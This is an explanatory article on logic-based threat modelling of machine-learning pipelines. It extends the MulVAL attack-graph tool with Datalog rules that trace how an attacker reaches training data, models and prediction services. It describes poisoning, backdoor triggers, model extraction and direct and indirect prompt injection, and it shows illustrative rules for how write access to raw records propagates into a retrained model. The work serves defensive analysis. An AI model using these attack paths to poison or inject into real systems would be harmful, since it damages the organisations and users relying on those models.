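# Logic-based threat modelling of machine-learning pipelines

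## Machine-learning pipelines, threat modelling and attack paths

Logic-based threat modelling is a method for analysing the security of a computer system. An analyst describes the system in short logical statements called facts, such as which program runs on which machine, which dataset trains which model, and who may read or change what. Rules then describe how attacks work, in the form "if an attacker can do A and B, the attacker can also do C". A program called an inference engine applies the rules to the facts until nothing new follows, which identifies everything the attacker could reach, and it records the steps. Researchers first built such tools for ordinary computer networks. One is MulVAL, an open-source analyser whose rules use the logic-programming language Datalog.

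In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) extended MulVAL to networks that contain machine-learning models, because they found that security staff had no practical tool for judging how exposed such models were. The extension has to describe how a company gets from stored data to a model that answers queries.

### From stored data to a working model

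A machine-learning model is a program that learns its decision rules from data instead of having a programmer write them. Data scientists often build one on a single computer. They take a fixed dataset, try out algorithms with scripts they start by hand, and deliver a trained model with a report on its performance. Bitton and colleagues call this a research pipeline. Once the model has to serve real users, a company needs a production pipeline, which takes in live data, usually runs on a cluster of computers, and moves from one step to the next automatically. Bitton and colleagues' description of the production pipeline draws on two industrial platforms, Uber's Michelangelo and Google's TensorFlow Extended.

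The data start in a data lake, a store for large volumes of raw records. An extraction job selects and combines the records that the task needs, and a validation step checks them for anomalies that could cause the model to learn something false. Software then cleans the data and computes features, the properties that the model takes as input, such as the amount and hour of a card payment. It also splits the data into separate sets for training, validation and testing. If the model learns from labelled examples, people or programs attach the labels.

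The features go into a feature store, a data warehouse that experiments, training and the live service all read from. Engineers like this arrangement because the model gets values computed the same way in training and in use. This arrangement also lets a single change in the feature store reach several other parts of the system.

The training component then runs a learning algorithm over the prepared data and produces the model, which is a file. An evaluation step measures its performance on unseen test data, and a validation step compares it with a baseline. A model repository stores the file with its version, results and settings. Some companies add an A/B test, in which the new model handles a small share of live data and the better of the old and new models stays in service. The serving component puts the chosen model behind an interface that other programs can query for predictions.

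After a model is deployed, patterns in live data change over time, which engineers call concept drift. A monitoring component therefore tracks the model's performance and can trigger new data collection or retraining when performance falls. This makes the pipeline a loop, so records that enter the data lake now may influence later versions of the deployed model.

### The main families of attack

The standard reference for the current names of attacks on models is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It separates predictive systems, which classify things or estimate quantities, from generative systems, which produce text or images.

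In an *evasion* attack, the attacker alters an input, not the model, so that the model misclassifies it. The change is often too small for a person to notice. An attacker who can only send queries and read the answers can still do this, and recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Criminals seem to use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who found 100 evasive examples among 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring.

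*Poisoning* happens during training. The attacker inserts or changes training examples, or tampers with the model's parameters, so that the finished model performs badly in general or fails on inputs the attacker chooses. A backdoor is a variant in which the model fails whenever an input contains a particular trigger pattern. The NIST report rates poisoning as difficult in practice because it requires some control over training. The report's documented cases are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. In each case, the model kept learning from new data after its release, which gave outsiders the control they would otherwise have lacked.

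*Membership inference* is a privacy attack in which the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. This can be harmful even if nothing else leaks. For example, if the training data come from a study of patients with a rare disease, an attacker who learns that someone's record was included also learns their diagnosis.

*Model extraction* means learning a model's architecture or parameters, usually by sending it carefully chosen queries. Bitton and colleagues also count building a substitute that behaves much like the original. They add that an attacker who has already broken into the machine that holds the model file can copy it without sending any queries.

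*Prompt injection* is an attack on large language models, which receive instructions and data in one stream of text. The attacker writes input that the model treats as an instruction, against the wishes of the application's developer. The attacker may be the model's user (direct injection) or a third party who plants the text in a web page, email or document that the model will later read (indirect injection). Bitton and colleagues do not include prompt injection in their list of eight threats to machine-learning systems.

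These names describe what happens to a model but show little of how an attacker gets into a position to cause it. The NIST report deliberately leaves attacks on the underlying platforms to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. That division is reasonable for a reference work but awkward for anyone who has to defend a whole pipeline.

### Threat modelling and attack paths

Threat modelling systematically identifies what in a system needs protection, who might attack it, what those attackers can already do, and how they could go on to cause harm. Some years before the MulVAL extension, *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) proposed treating a machine-learning system's entire data pipeline as the attack surface, from the collection of inputs to the action that follows a prediction. Previous threat models had considered learning algorithms in isolation.

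Practitioners appear to think in similar terms. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at European start-ups, who tended to describe whole workflows with several components. The interviewees also often ran different kinds of security together, and one of them might begin a sentence on evasion and end it on cryptographic keys. The researchers treat this as confusion, and for someone choosing a defence it probably is. But an attacker has no reason to respect the boundary either. (Fifteen people at companies with fewer than 200 employees can't settle how common either habit is.)

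An attack path is a chain of steps in which each step gives the attacker what the next one requires, up to some goal. Suppose a flaw in a company's log collector lets an outsider write files on one machine. If a nightly job copies those logs into the data lake, and a fraud detector retrains on them every week, the outsider can feed examples to the detector without touching the machine it runs on. A security team that grades the flaw by itself will give it a low priority, and a machine-learning team that studies only the detector will never hear of the log collector, so both teams will miss the attack path.

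Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, count this chaining among the main difficulties of defending AI systems, since the links may sit at different levels of the software and hardware, and in different organisations' infrastructure. In one of their examples, an attacker uses an ordinary code-injection flaw to manipulate a model's inputs and so carry out a prompt injection that affects other users and agents further along. They also point out that control usually weakens as it passes from one component to the next. An attacker who can change a training set at will influences what the model does without necessarily dictating it, and the strength of that influence depends on the case.

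Network analysers such as MulVAL had been finding attack chains for years before Bitton and colleagues took up the subject. MulVAL represents a machine by its installed software, running services, file permissions and permitted network connections, so it treats a training set like any other file. If an attacker can overwrite the training set, MulVAL records only that the attacker can overwrite a file on that machine. But changing the training set also alters the decisions of the model, which may run on other machines. More scanning would not fix this omission, because MulVAL has no way to express that a certain file trains a certain model. Bitton and colleagues set out to add that relation and the others that a pipeline contains.

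### Checklists, catalogues and attack trees

Security teams already have several established ways to model threats, and they produce different things.

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* explains that the analyst considers whether each kind applies to each element of a data-flow diagram, which produces a list of possible threats for each element. Microsoft has had documented threat-modelling methods since 1999, and Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* presents the element-by-element version as one that non-experts can use. An analyst using it would very likely list tampering as a threat to a training set, but would still have to work out what that tampering leads to elsewhere.

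MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with case studies and mitigations. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) values it chiefly as a shared vocabulary and says that without one, teams overlook risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. ATLAS provides general knowledge about attacks, which a team must then apply to its own system. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues object that this requires a new analysis of the product for every attack and more insight into each part of the pipeline than most defenders have. They are arguing for their own method, but the objection still holds for any company that buys datasets or ready-made models.

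An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and, beneath it, the alternative or joint steps that would achieve it. It shows attack paths, but people usually draw it by hand, so it contains only the combinations of steps they thought of, and someone has to revise it when the system changes.

The logical method also outputs paths, but here the inference engine finds the combinations. The analyst supplies the facts and the rules separately, without having to foresee how they will fit together. After a change to the system, the analyst only has to correct the facts and run the engine again. However, the analyst must state everything explicitly, because the engine cannot fill gaps with common sense as a person drawing an attack tree can.

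### An example deployment

Bitton and colleagues demonstrate their extension on a small company network that they deliberately made simple and vulnerable. It has eight components, including two firewalls. The company divides its network into a DMZ, the outer zone for machines the public may contact, and a LAN, the internal network behind it.

| Component | Location | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Client application | Internet | Queries the prediction service |
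| Web server | DMZ | Hosts the company's public website |
| Prediction service | DMZ | Runs the current model and answers queries |
| Feature store | LAN | Holds the features, including the training data |
| Training server | LAN | Trains the model on data from the feature store |
| Model repository | LAN | Keeps trained models with their versions, results and settings |

Every hour, the prediction service receives a new model trained on fresh data from the feature store. For simplicity, the researchers left out A/B testing between training and deployment. They also assume that an attacker can take over the client application by posing as a legitimate customer.

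Firewall 1 controls traffic between the internet and the company. It lets outsiders connect to the web server and the prediction service, and it lets machines on the LAN open ordinary web connections to the outside. Firewall 2 protects the LAN. It lets the web server and the prediction service connect to the feature store. Each firewall blocks everything else. Firewall 2 allows no connection between the training server and the prediction service, although the hourly delivery of a new model seems to need one.

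The paper also gives inconsistent numbers for ports, the numbered channels on which network services listen. The prediction service appears on port 80 in one passage, 8080 in another and 3036 in a third, while the feature store is sometimes on 3036 and sometimes on 3306. A human reader will take these for slips, but they can change the results of an inference engine, which compares values literally. If one fact put the feature store on port 3036 and the firewall's fact opened only port 3306, the engine would infer that nobody in the DMZ could connect to the store.

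## Facts, rules and the attack graph they produce

MulVAL's language, Datalog, has only a few kinds of expression.

A *predicate* is a named relation with a fixed number of arguments. MulVAL's predicate `hacl`, short for host access control list, has four: a source, a destination, a protocol and a port. An argument can be a *constant*, which names one particular thing, or a *variable*, which starts with a capital letter and can stand for any constant. A *fact* is a statement that a relation holds. For example, `hacl(internet, webServer, tcp, 80)` means that the network lets machines on the internet connect to port 80 of the web server using the TCP protocol. An analyst or a scanner enters the primitive facts, and the engine adds derived facts by applying rules.

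A *rule* has a conclusion on the left, called the head, and a list of preconditions on the right, called the body. The sign `:-` between them means "if", and the commas between preconditions mean "and".

Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, give MulVAL's rule for breaking into a machine over the network. With some variables renamed and the preconditions reordered, which doesn't affect the meaning, it is:

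```
execCode(Attacker, Machine, Account) :-
    netAccess(Attacker, Machine, Protocol, Port),
    networkService(Machine, Program, Protocol, Port, Account),
    vulExists(Machine, Flaw, Program, remoteExploit, privEscalation).
```

An attacker can run any code on a machine, with the privileges of some account, if three conditions hold: the attacker can reach a port on the machine, a program running under that account listens on that port, and the program has a flaw that lets a remote attacker take over its privileges.

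A variable that appears in more than one precondition must have the same value in each. `Port` appears in two, so the flawed program must be listening on the port that the attacker can reach. The rule covers every flaw of this type, including those discovered after it was written, because it names no particular flaw.

The original rule in *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) had five preconditions. One of the extra two required the attacker to be a malicious principal. The other separated the presence of a flaw, which a scanner reported, from its effect, which came from a public vulnerability database. The whole system needed only 24 rules because they described general methods of attack and left the individual flaws to the data.

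### Deriving facts until nothing new follows

Two more rules are enough for a first analysis of the example company. The direct-access rule gives an attacker network access to a port if the attacker is in a zone, such as the internet, that the network allows to connect to that port. The multi-hop rule gives an attacker who can run code on a machine network access to every port that machine may connect to.

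Suppose that the prediction service uses port 8080 and the feature store uses port 3306. Suppose also that the web server has the flaw from the MulVAL papers' own examples, number CVE-2002-0392 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, in its server program `httpd`. The primitive facts are then:

```
located(attacker, internet).
hacl(internet, webServer, tcp, 80).
hacl(internet, predictionService, tcp, 8080).
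hacl(webServer, featureStore, tcp, 3306).
hacl(predictionService, featureStore, tcp, 3306).
networkService(webServer, httpd, tcp, 80, apache).
networkService(predictionService, modelServer, tcp, 8080, serving).
networkService(featureStore, database, tcp, 3306, dbUser).
vulExists(webServer, 'CVE-2002-0392', httpd, remoteExploit, privEscalation).
```

In each round, the engine applies every rule to all the facts it has so far.

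| Round | New derived facts | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `netAccess(attacker, webServer, tcp, 80)` and `netAccess(attacker, predictionService, tcp, 8080)` | Direct access |
| 2 | `execCode(attacker, webServer, apache)` | Remote exploit |
| 3 | `netAccess(attacker, featureStore, tcp, 3306)` | Multi-hop access |
| 4 | None | |

By round 4, the attacker can reach the feature store, and a program is listening there. But the facts include no flaw in that program, so the exploit rule doesn't apply, and the engine stops. The engine treats whatever it cannot derive as false, a convention called the closed-world assumption. An attacker in this position might still be able to change the training data, for instance with a stolen password, but these three rules do not cover passwords or training data.

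The final set of facts is the *least fixed point* of the rules. If F is the set of primitive facts, and T(S) is the set containing F and every conclusion whose preconditions are all in S, then the rounds compute S₀ = F, S₁ = T(S₀), S₂ = T(S₁) and so on. In the example, S₃ is a fixed point because T(S₃) = S₃, so another round would change nothing. The process always ends because a finite number of predicates and constants can form only a finite number of facts.

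"Least" means that the set contains only the facts that the rules require. This matters when rules are circular, as two of MulVAL's are. An attacker who controls a machine's administrator account can write its files, and one who can write the files can plant a malicious program and so gain control of the account. Suppose someone added both capabilities on the training server to the final set above. The enlarged set would also be a fixed point, since each capability would justify the other. But the least fixed point excludes both, because no attack leads to either from the internet.

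Datalog is a subset of Prolog, but a standard Prolog system would loop forever on such a circle. MulVAL therefore runs on XSB, a Prolog system that stores each answer when it first computes it and then reuses it. XSB works backwards from a question instead of forwards in rounds, but it arrives at the same facts, and the order of the rules makes no difference.

### The logical attack graph

The final set of facts gives the attacker's capabilities without the reasons for them. To recover the reasons, in 2006 Ou and colleagues changed the engine so that it recorded every successful application of a rule, with the conclusion and the facts that satisfied each precondition. A second program turns these records into a *logical attack graph*, which they define as a tuple `(N_r, N_p, N_d, E, L, G)`:

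- `N_r` is the set of rule nodes (they call them derivation nodes), one for each recorded application of a rule.
- `N_p` is the set of primitive facts.
- `N_d` is the set of derived facts.
- `E` is the set of edges, which connect facts to rule nodes and never connect two facts or two rule nodes directly.
- `L` gives each node its label, which is either a fact or the name of a rule.
- `G` is the derived fact that the attacker wants to make true.

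The definition's correctness condition is that, for every rule node, the statement "if all the facts the node uses hold, the fact it produces holds" must be an instance of the rule in the node's label.

A rule node is an AND node because it needs all its inputs. A derived fact is an OR node because any rule node that produces it is enough. Primitive facts need no support within the graph.

Published attack graphs differ in edge direction and node shape. In 2006 Ou and colleagues pointed the edges from a conclusion back to its causes, while Bitton and colleagues point them from causes to conclusion, the direction in which an attack proceeds. Rectangles represent rules in the 2006 paper but primitive facts in the output of the MulVAL tool, which *Extending Attack Graphs to Represent Cyber-Attacks in Communication Protocols* (Stan, Bitton and colleagues, 2019) reproduces.

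In the example, the goal is access to the feature store, and edges point in the direction of the attack. The attacker's location and the firewall's permission for port 80 lead into a direct-access node, which produces access to the web server. That access, the fact that `httpd` is listening and the fact that it has a flaw lead into a remote-exploit node, which produces code execution on the web server. Code execution and the permission for the web server to reach the feature store lead into a multi-hop node, which produces the goal. The graph has eleven nodes (five primitive facts, three rule nodes and three derived facts) and a single attack path.

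Each derived fact in this graph has only one cause, so the OR makes no difference yet. A flaw in the prediction service would give at least one derived fact a second cause. An analyst can add a hypothetical flaw as a primitive fact and run the engine again, and MulVAL can do this automatically for every program, or every pair of programs, on a network. In 2005, Ou and colleagues tested this on a simulated network of 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of software. Testing every hypothetical flaw individually took 12 seconds, and testing every pair took 273 seconds.

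The invented flaw adds a second chain from the internet through the prediction service to the feature store. The graph grows to 20 nodes, and two multi-hop nodes now produce the goal. Patching the web server removes one input of one exploit node, which disables that node and every node that depends only on it. The other multi-hop node still produces the goal, so the company has to break both chains to protect the feature store.

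Circular rules can also put loops in the graph. A valid attack path must trace back to primitive facts. A loop is useless if one fact on it is true only because of a second fact that the first is supposed to help explain. Deleting every edge that closes a loop could remove part of a genuine attack, because an attack that enters the loop at another point may use the same edge. Ou and colleagues describe a test for useless edges in the 2006 paper, but they had not yet implemented it.

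### From network states to single capabilities

The first automatically generated attack graphs had a different kind of node. Professional attack teams drew their graphs by hand, which Sheyner, Haines and colleagues (2002) considered impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. To replace this method, their paper *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* used a model checker, a program that explores a system's possible states and tests whether a required property holds in all of them.

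One property that Sheyner and colleagues checked was that an intruder never gains administrator rights on a database machine without setting off an alarm. If a property fails, a model checker normally reports one sequence of events that violates it. Sheyner and colleagues modified the NuSMV checker to return all such sequences as a graph. *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004) reprints their argument that the graph is exhaustive (it covers every attack in the model) and succinct (it contains only states from which the intruder can succeed).

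Each node in such a graph is a complete state of the network, with a value for every variable: which services are running, which machines trust each other, and which privileges the intruder has on each machine. With n yes-or-no variables, there are 2ⁿ possible states. Many never occur, but there can still be too many that do.

Suppose an attacker can take over any of ten machines directly, and none of the ten attacks affects the others. The attacker may hold any combination of the machines, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, with 5,120 single steps between them. The attacker can take over all ten in 3,628,800 different orders. All the useful information fits in ten facts, each stating that the attacker can take over a particular machine.

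The real tool ran into this problem early. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) reports that a test with five machines and eight exploits took two hours and produced 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. The paper proposed a method that needed at most 229 nodes for the same problem, one for each bit the test used to represent a state.

An explicit assumption of *monotonicity* made this possible: an attacker never loses a capability once it is gained, so no step in an attack can undo the conditions another step needs. The order of independent steps then doesn't matter, and neither does the combination of capabilities the attacker holds at any moment. The analysis can mark each capability as attainable once and never revisit it. If steps could destroy capabilities, an attacker might be able to gain A or B but never hold both, and separate marks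 for A and B would not show that. The analysis would then have to track combinations of capabilities, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of capabilities.

Ammann and colleagues compute the marks in layers, much like the rounds above. The first layer contains whatever a single exploit can achieve from the starting position, the second contains what becomes possible after that, and so on. With |A| attributes, including capabilities, and |E| exploits, the work is at most proportional to |A|² · |E|. Each layer must add at least one new attribute, so there are at most |A| layers, and within each layer the algorithm checks every exploit against every attribute.

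Monotonicity rules out preconditions that require something to be false, such as "no alarm has sounded yet". Ammann and colleagues reworked a version of Sheyner and colleagues' example without such a precondition, although the property being checked there seems to require one. They found three chains of exploits that led to the goal, labelled the exploits that an intrusion detector would notice, and saw that only one chain avoided detection. This works because the alarm depends on which exploits a chain contains, not on their order.

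Ammann and colleagues concede that some attacks break the assumption. In one, the attacker relays traffic through an intermediate machine and uses up its only free port, so a second relay to another target should be impossible. They argue that a clever attacker could switch the port back and forth between the targets. Another attack crashes the login service it exploits, but it also gives the attacker administrator rights, which are usually enough to restart the service. Their laboratory had spent more than a year encoding exploits from training courses for penetration testers without finding a case where the assumption was harder to defend. They call this "hardly a guarantee", and where the assumption fails, the analysis can derive attacks that nobody could carry out.

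Later surveys treat this as a basic division between attack graphs. Wachter's *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (2023) distinguishes state-enumeration graphs, where each node represents the state of the whole network, from dependency graphs, where each node represents one condition. MulVAL produces dependency graphs.

### MulVAL and the size of its graphs

Monotonicity suits Datalog because a Datalog program only adds facts. In 2005 Ou and colleagues combined the two in MulVAL and connected it to existing scanners and vulnerability databases, so nobody had to model each exploit by hand. They tried it on part of a real network with about 700 users. The scanner found four flaws on the workstations. MulVAL showed that only one, in a library for reading images, would let an outsider access users' files. The other three required an account on the machine, and the administrators trusted everyone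 who had one. The administrators patched only the library, which saved them from restarting machines that normally ran for months. On simulated networks, the reasoning took 3.85 seconds for 1,000 machines and 15.8 seconds for 2,000.

This first MulVAL could print individual attack paths but could not produce a complete graph. The 2006 paper added the graph and a proof of how large it can get. The proof rests on counting the ways to fill in a rule's variables. In MulVAL's rule set at the time, the multi-hop rule had the most, because it involves two machines, the one the attacker controls and the one that machine connects to. On a network of N machines, each can take N values, giving N² combinations. The number of possible values for other variables, such as ports, does not grow with the network. The engine therefore takes on the order of N² derivation steps. Each step creates one rule node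 with a limited number of connections, so the graph's size is also on the order of N².

Ou and colleagues tested this on simulated networks of up to 1,000 machines. In the worst case, where every machine could connect to every other, the number of recorded steps grew with N² as predicted. Running time grew somewhat faster, between N² and N³, which they attribute to slow look-ups in the program that assembles the graph. They also ran Sheyner's tool, which took about 15 minutes on ten machines with five flaws each and produced a graph of ten million edges. Sheyner's tool ran on an older and weaker computer than MulVAL did, so the two running times are not directly comparable, but a faster processor would not have changed the exponential growth in its running time.

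The N² bound is specific to that set of rules. For instance, Bitton and colleagues' extension has a predicate for data-processing jobs that refers to three machines: one that runs the job, one that holds the input and one that receives the output. Rules that use it could in principle have N³ instances. The growth is still polynomial, as it is for any fixed set of Datalog rules, and a real pipeline has far fewer than N³ jobs.

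### A small graph can contain a vast number of paths

MulVAL can build, in polynomial time, a graph that contains all the attack paths. Enumerating the paths means listing them one by one, and the list can be exponentially longer than the graph. Descriptions of MulVAL often overstate what it does in polynomial time. Bitton and colleagues, for example, write that it "enumerates all possible attack paths in a polynomial time".

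If an attack has n stages and the attacker can complete each stage using either of two flaws, each stage adds five nodes to the graph: two flaws, two rule nodes and one derived fact that either rule node can produce. With one more node for the attacker's starting position, the graph has 5n + 1 nodes and 6n edges. An attack path uses one of the two flaws at each stage, and the choices are independent, so there are 2ⁿ paths.

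| Stages | Nodes | Edges | Attack paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 18 | 8 |
| 10 | 51 | 60 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 101 | 120 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 151 | 180 | 1,073,741,824 |

The graph stays small because it stores each stage once, however many paths pass through it, whereas a list of paths repeats the stage in each one.

This also happens in real networks. When Ou and colleagues used the original MulVAL to print separate paths for a network of only 20 machines, the number of paths exploded, which was one reason to generate a graph instead.

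An analyst can answer many questions without a list of paths. To find out whether a patch would protect the feature store, the analyst can delete the fact about the flaw and run the engine again. The analyst can also quickly find a *minimal* attack, meaning one in which every exploit is necessary. Ammann and colleagues give a method whose running time grows with the square of the number of exploits. Finding the attack with the fewest exploits is much harder. They cite a proof by Sheyner and colleagues that this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. A tool advertised as finding such an attack on a large network is therefore probably either approximating or relying on some special feature of the graph.

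## Describing components, data flows and access rights as predicates

MulVAL's own predicates describe machines, programs, files and network connections. To cover a pipeline, an analyst also has to state which data train which model, which jobs move the data, and which machine holds each file. Bitton and colleagues (preprint 2021; *ACM Computing Surveys* 2023) extend MulVAL with primitive predicates for all 15 assets they list, from the data lake to the component that monitors the finished model. They print a sample of these predicates in the paper and provide the rest in an accompanying file.

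### Components, data and jobs

Most predicate names in the paper end in a number that should give the count of arguments, but these numbers are unreliable. For example, `model6` has six arguments in one listing and five in another, which omits the model's own identifier. Datalog treats predicates with different numbers of arguments as unrelated, so a fact in the shorter form would never satisfy a rule written for the longer one. The table below uses the six-argument version and drops the numbers from the names.

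| Predicate | Arguments, in order |
|---|---|
| `algorithm` | Source code of the learning algorithm; machine that holds it |
| `model` | Pipeline; algorithm; model file; machine that holds the model; training data; machine that holds the training data |
| `trainingData` | Pipeline; model that learns from the data; the data; machine that holds them |
| `dataTransformationJob` | Job; machine that runs it; input data; machine that holds the input; output data; machine that receives the output |
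| `clusterWorker` | Worker machine; its cluster's gateway; its cluster's master |
| `performanceMonitoring` | Pipeline; model; data for measuring performance; machine that does the monitoring; program in charge |
| `triggerModelTraining` | Pipeline; model; monitoring machine; training machine |
| `triggerDataExtraction` | Pipeline; model; monitoring machine; machine that runs the data job |

Bitton and colleagues identify files by their paths and machines by their IP addresses. Short names are easier to read, so the example company's pipeline is called `scoring` here and its model `scorer`. The company's eight components include neither a store for raw data nor a monitoring server. Suppose it has both, with the raw data on a small cluster inside the LAN:

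```
algorithm(trainScript, trainingServer).
model(scoring, trainScript, scorer, modelRepository, trainingSet, featureStore).
model(scoring, trainScript, scorer, predictionService, trainingSet, featureStore).
trainingData(scoring, scorer, trainingSet, featureStore).

rawData(records, gateway).
clusterWorker(worker1, gateway, master).
clusterWorker(worker2, gateway, master).
dataTransformationJob(buildFeatures, gateway, records, gateway, features, featureStore).
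dataTransformationJob(selectTraining, trainingServer, features, featureStore, trainingSet, featureStore).

performanceMonitoring(scoring, scorer, recentResults, monitorServer, driftCheck).
triggerModelTraining(scoring, scorer, monitorServer, trainingServer).
triggerDataExtraction(scoring, scorer, monitorServer, gateway).
```

The model needs two facts because it exists in two places, the repository and the prediction service. An analyst who entered only the repository copy would miss an attacker who takes the file from the prediction service, which is the more exposed machine.

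The last three facts describe control. An attacker who takes over `monitorServer` could start a round of training right after planting bad records, instead of waiting for the next round. The final argument of `performanceMonitoring` names the program that does the monitoring, so if a scanner finds a flaw in `driftCheck`, the analyst can see which model it concerns.

### Copying data and jobs across a cluster

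On a cluster, as Bitton and colleagues describe it, the master schedules the work, the workers store data and carry out the tasks, and data and jobs enter through the gateway. The analyst describes each dataset and job once, at the gateway, and two rules copy them to the workers:

```
rawData(Data, Worker) :-
    rawData(Data, Gateway),
    clusterWorker(Worker, Gateway, Master).

dataTransformationJob(Job, Worker, Input, Worker, Output, OutMachine) :-
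    dataTransformationJob(Job, Gateway, Input, Gateway, Output, OutMachine),
    clusterWorker(Worker, Gateway, Master).
```

In the example, the first rule derives that `worker1` and `worker2` both hold the raw records. The second derives that `buildFeatures` also runs on each worker, reads its input there and still sends its output to the feature store. `selectTraining` stays on the training server because that server isn't a gateway. Once these facts are derived, a break-in at any worker counts as a break-in at a machine that holds raw data. A cluster with 500 workers would need 500 `clusterWorker` facts but only one fact for each dataset and each job.

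`Gateway` appears twice in the job rule's first precondition, so the rule copies a job only if it both runs on the gateway and reads its input there. If a job submitted at the gateway reads from a database elsewhere, the engine won't place it on the workers. In the paper's text, data and jobs spread from the master, but in its rules they spread from the gateway, and any value of `Master` satisfies the rules. An analyst who followed the text and entered the raw data at the master would get no copies.

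The data rule also puts the whole dataset on every worker, but real clusters commonly split a dataset among workers. An attacker on one worker may therefore be able to steal less data than the engine derives. This matters less for poisoning, because many of the attacks Bitton and colleagues review need only a small number of altered training examples.

### From files and ports to access to a model

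Bitton and colleagues distinguish 11 access capabilities. They include access to the model file, the raw data, the training data and its labels, and the ability to send queries. Each has a predicate that names a principal, a pipeline, a model and a level of access, and similar predicates record what the attacker knows. An analyst can enter a capability as a primitive fact, but a rule can often derive it from what MulVAL has already worked out. The rule for reading a model is:

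```
modelAccess(P, Pipeline, Model, read) :-
    malicious(P),
    model(Pipeline, Algorithm, Model, Machine, Data, DataMachine),
    accessFile(P, Machine, read, Model).
```

The predicate `accessFile` comes from Ou and colleagues' original MulVAL and states that a principal can read or write a given file on a given machine. If an attacker takes over an account on the model repository that can read `scorer`, MulVAL derives the file access, and this rule adds that the file is a model. The paper describes the precondition `malicious(P)` but omits it from the printed rule. Without this precondition, the engine would also derive model access for every data scientist who may open the file, which would be correct but would clutter the graph.

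Query access depends on the network instead. In a simplified form, without a further access-control precondition, the rule is:

```
queryAccess(P, Pipeline, Model, Type) :-
    malicious(P),
    predictionService(Pipeline, Model, Interface, Machine, Program, Protocol, Port, Type),
    netAccess(P, Machine, Protocol, Port).
```

The attacker on the internet could already reach port 8080 of the prediction service in the first round of the earlier analysis. Suppose the analyst adds `malicious(attacker)` and this fact, in which `predictionService` is the name of both the predicate and the machine:

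```
predictionService(scoring, scorer, api, predictionService, modelServer, tcp, 8080, decision).
```

The engine derives `queryAccess(attacker, scoring, scorer, decision)` in the second round. The attacker needs no software flaw, because they use the service as a customer would. The value `decision` means the service returns only its answer. A service that also returns the probability of each possible answer would have the value `score`, which allows more kinds of attack.

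The rule gives query access to anyone who can reach the port. This fits Bitton and colleagues' example, in which they assume the attacker can pose as a legitimate customer. If a service demands a password or key, the rule needs a precondition for that credential, or the engine will derive false paths.

### A rule for data lineage

Write access to the raw records matters because it can affect everything the company later computes from them. The three rules below trace that effect. They are illustrative and do not appear in Bitton and colleagues' published listings, although the second and third use their predicates.

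```
influencesData(P, Data, Machine) :-
    accessFile(P, Machine, write, Data).

influencesData(P, Output, OutMachine) :-
    influencesData(P, Input, InMachine),
    dataTransformationJob(Job, JobMachine, Input, InMachine, Output, OutMachine).

influencesModel(P, Pipeline, Model) :-
    influencesData(P, Data, DataMachine),
    model(Pipeline, Algorithm, Model, Machine, Data, DataMachine),
    modelRetrainedContinuously(Pipeline, Model).
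```

The first rule starts the chain of influence at write access. The second extends influence from a job's input to its output, and the third extends it from the training data to the model, provided the company keeps retraining the model. The example company retrains its model every hour, so the analyst enters `modelRetrainedContinuously(scoring, scorer)`.

Suppose an attacker has gained write access to `records` on the gateway, for instance through a flaw in a log collector. Leaving aside the copies for the workers, the engine derives one new fact in each round:

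| Round | New derived fact | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `influencesData(attacker, records, gateway)` | Write access to the file |
| 2 | `influencesData(attacker, features, featureStore)` | The job `buildFeatures` |
| 3 | `influencesData(attacker, trainingSet, featureStore)` | The job `selectTraining` |
| 4 | `influencesModel(attacker, scoring, scorer)` | Hourly retraining |

The attacker never connects to the feature store or the training server. The last fact applies to the next version of the model, because the version in service was trained on older data. The facts don't distinguish the two versions, because Datalog does not represent time and both versions have the same name. The same chain works from `worker1`, because the cluster rules already imply that a copy of the job is there.

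*Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli, 2025) extends MulVAL with a rule of the same form. A piece of software inherits a known flaw if the build step that produced it used flawed software as input. The predicate for flawed software appears in both the head and the body of the rule, so the engine can follow a chain of any length, though this can become slow. On a single computer, the extension took 53 seconds for 3,000 machines with 39,000 pieces of software, but 4 hours and 46 minutes for 15,000 machines with 195,000 pieces, which is far more than the number of datasets most companies have.

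The comparison with software is inexact because a flawed library usually remains flawed when a build step copies it into a program, whereas a false record that passes through cleaning, aggregation and training may affect the model strongly or not at all. The predicate `influencesModel` doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

### A validation step that rejects anomalies

The pipeline's validation step is meant to reject abnormal records, but if the analyst enters it as an ordinary `dataTransformationJob`, the lineage rule carries the attacker's influence through it as it would through any other job. If the analyst leaves the job out, the chain stops there, and under the closed-world assumption the engine treats the model as safe from anyone upstream.

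Soeiro and colleagues model some protections in the second way. By default, malicious code running in one isolated build container does not reach another. It can still spread if the facts include a flaw that permits an escape, or if the second container uses software built in the first. This default suits containers because an escape usually depends on a specific flaw that someone can look up. Anomaly detectors have no comparable list of flaws. An attacker who knows roughly what normal records look like can write false ones that resemble them, so treating the detector as blocking the attack by default would miss attack paths.

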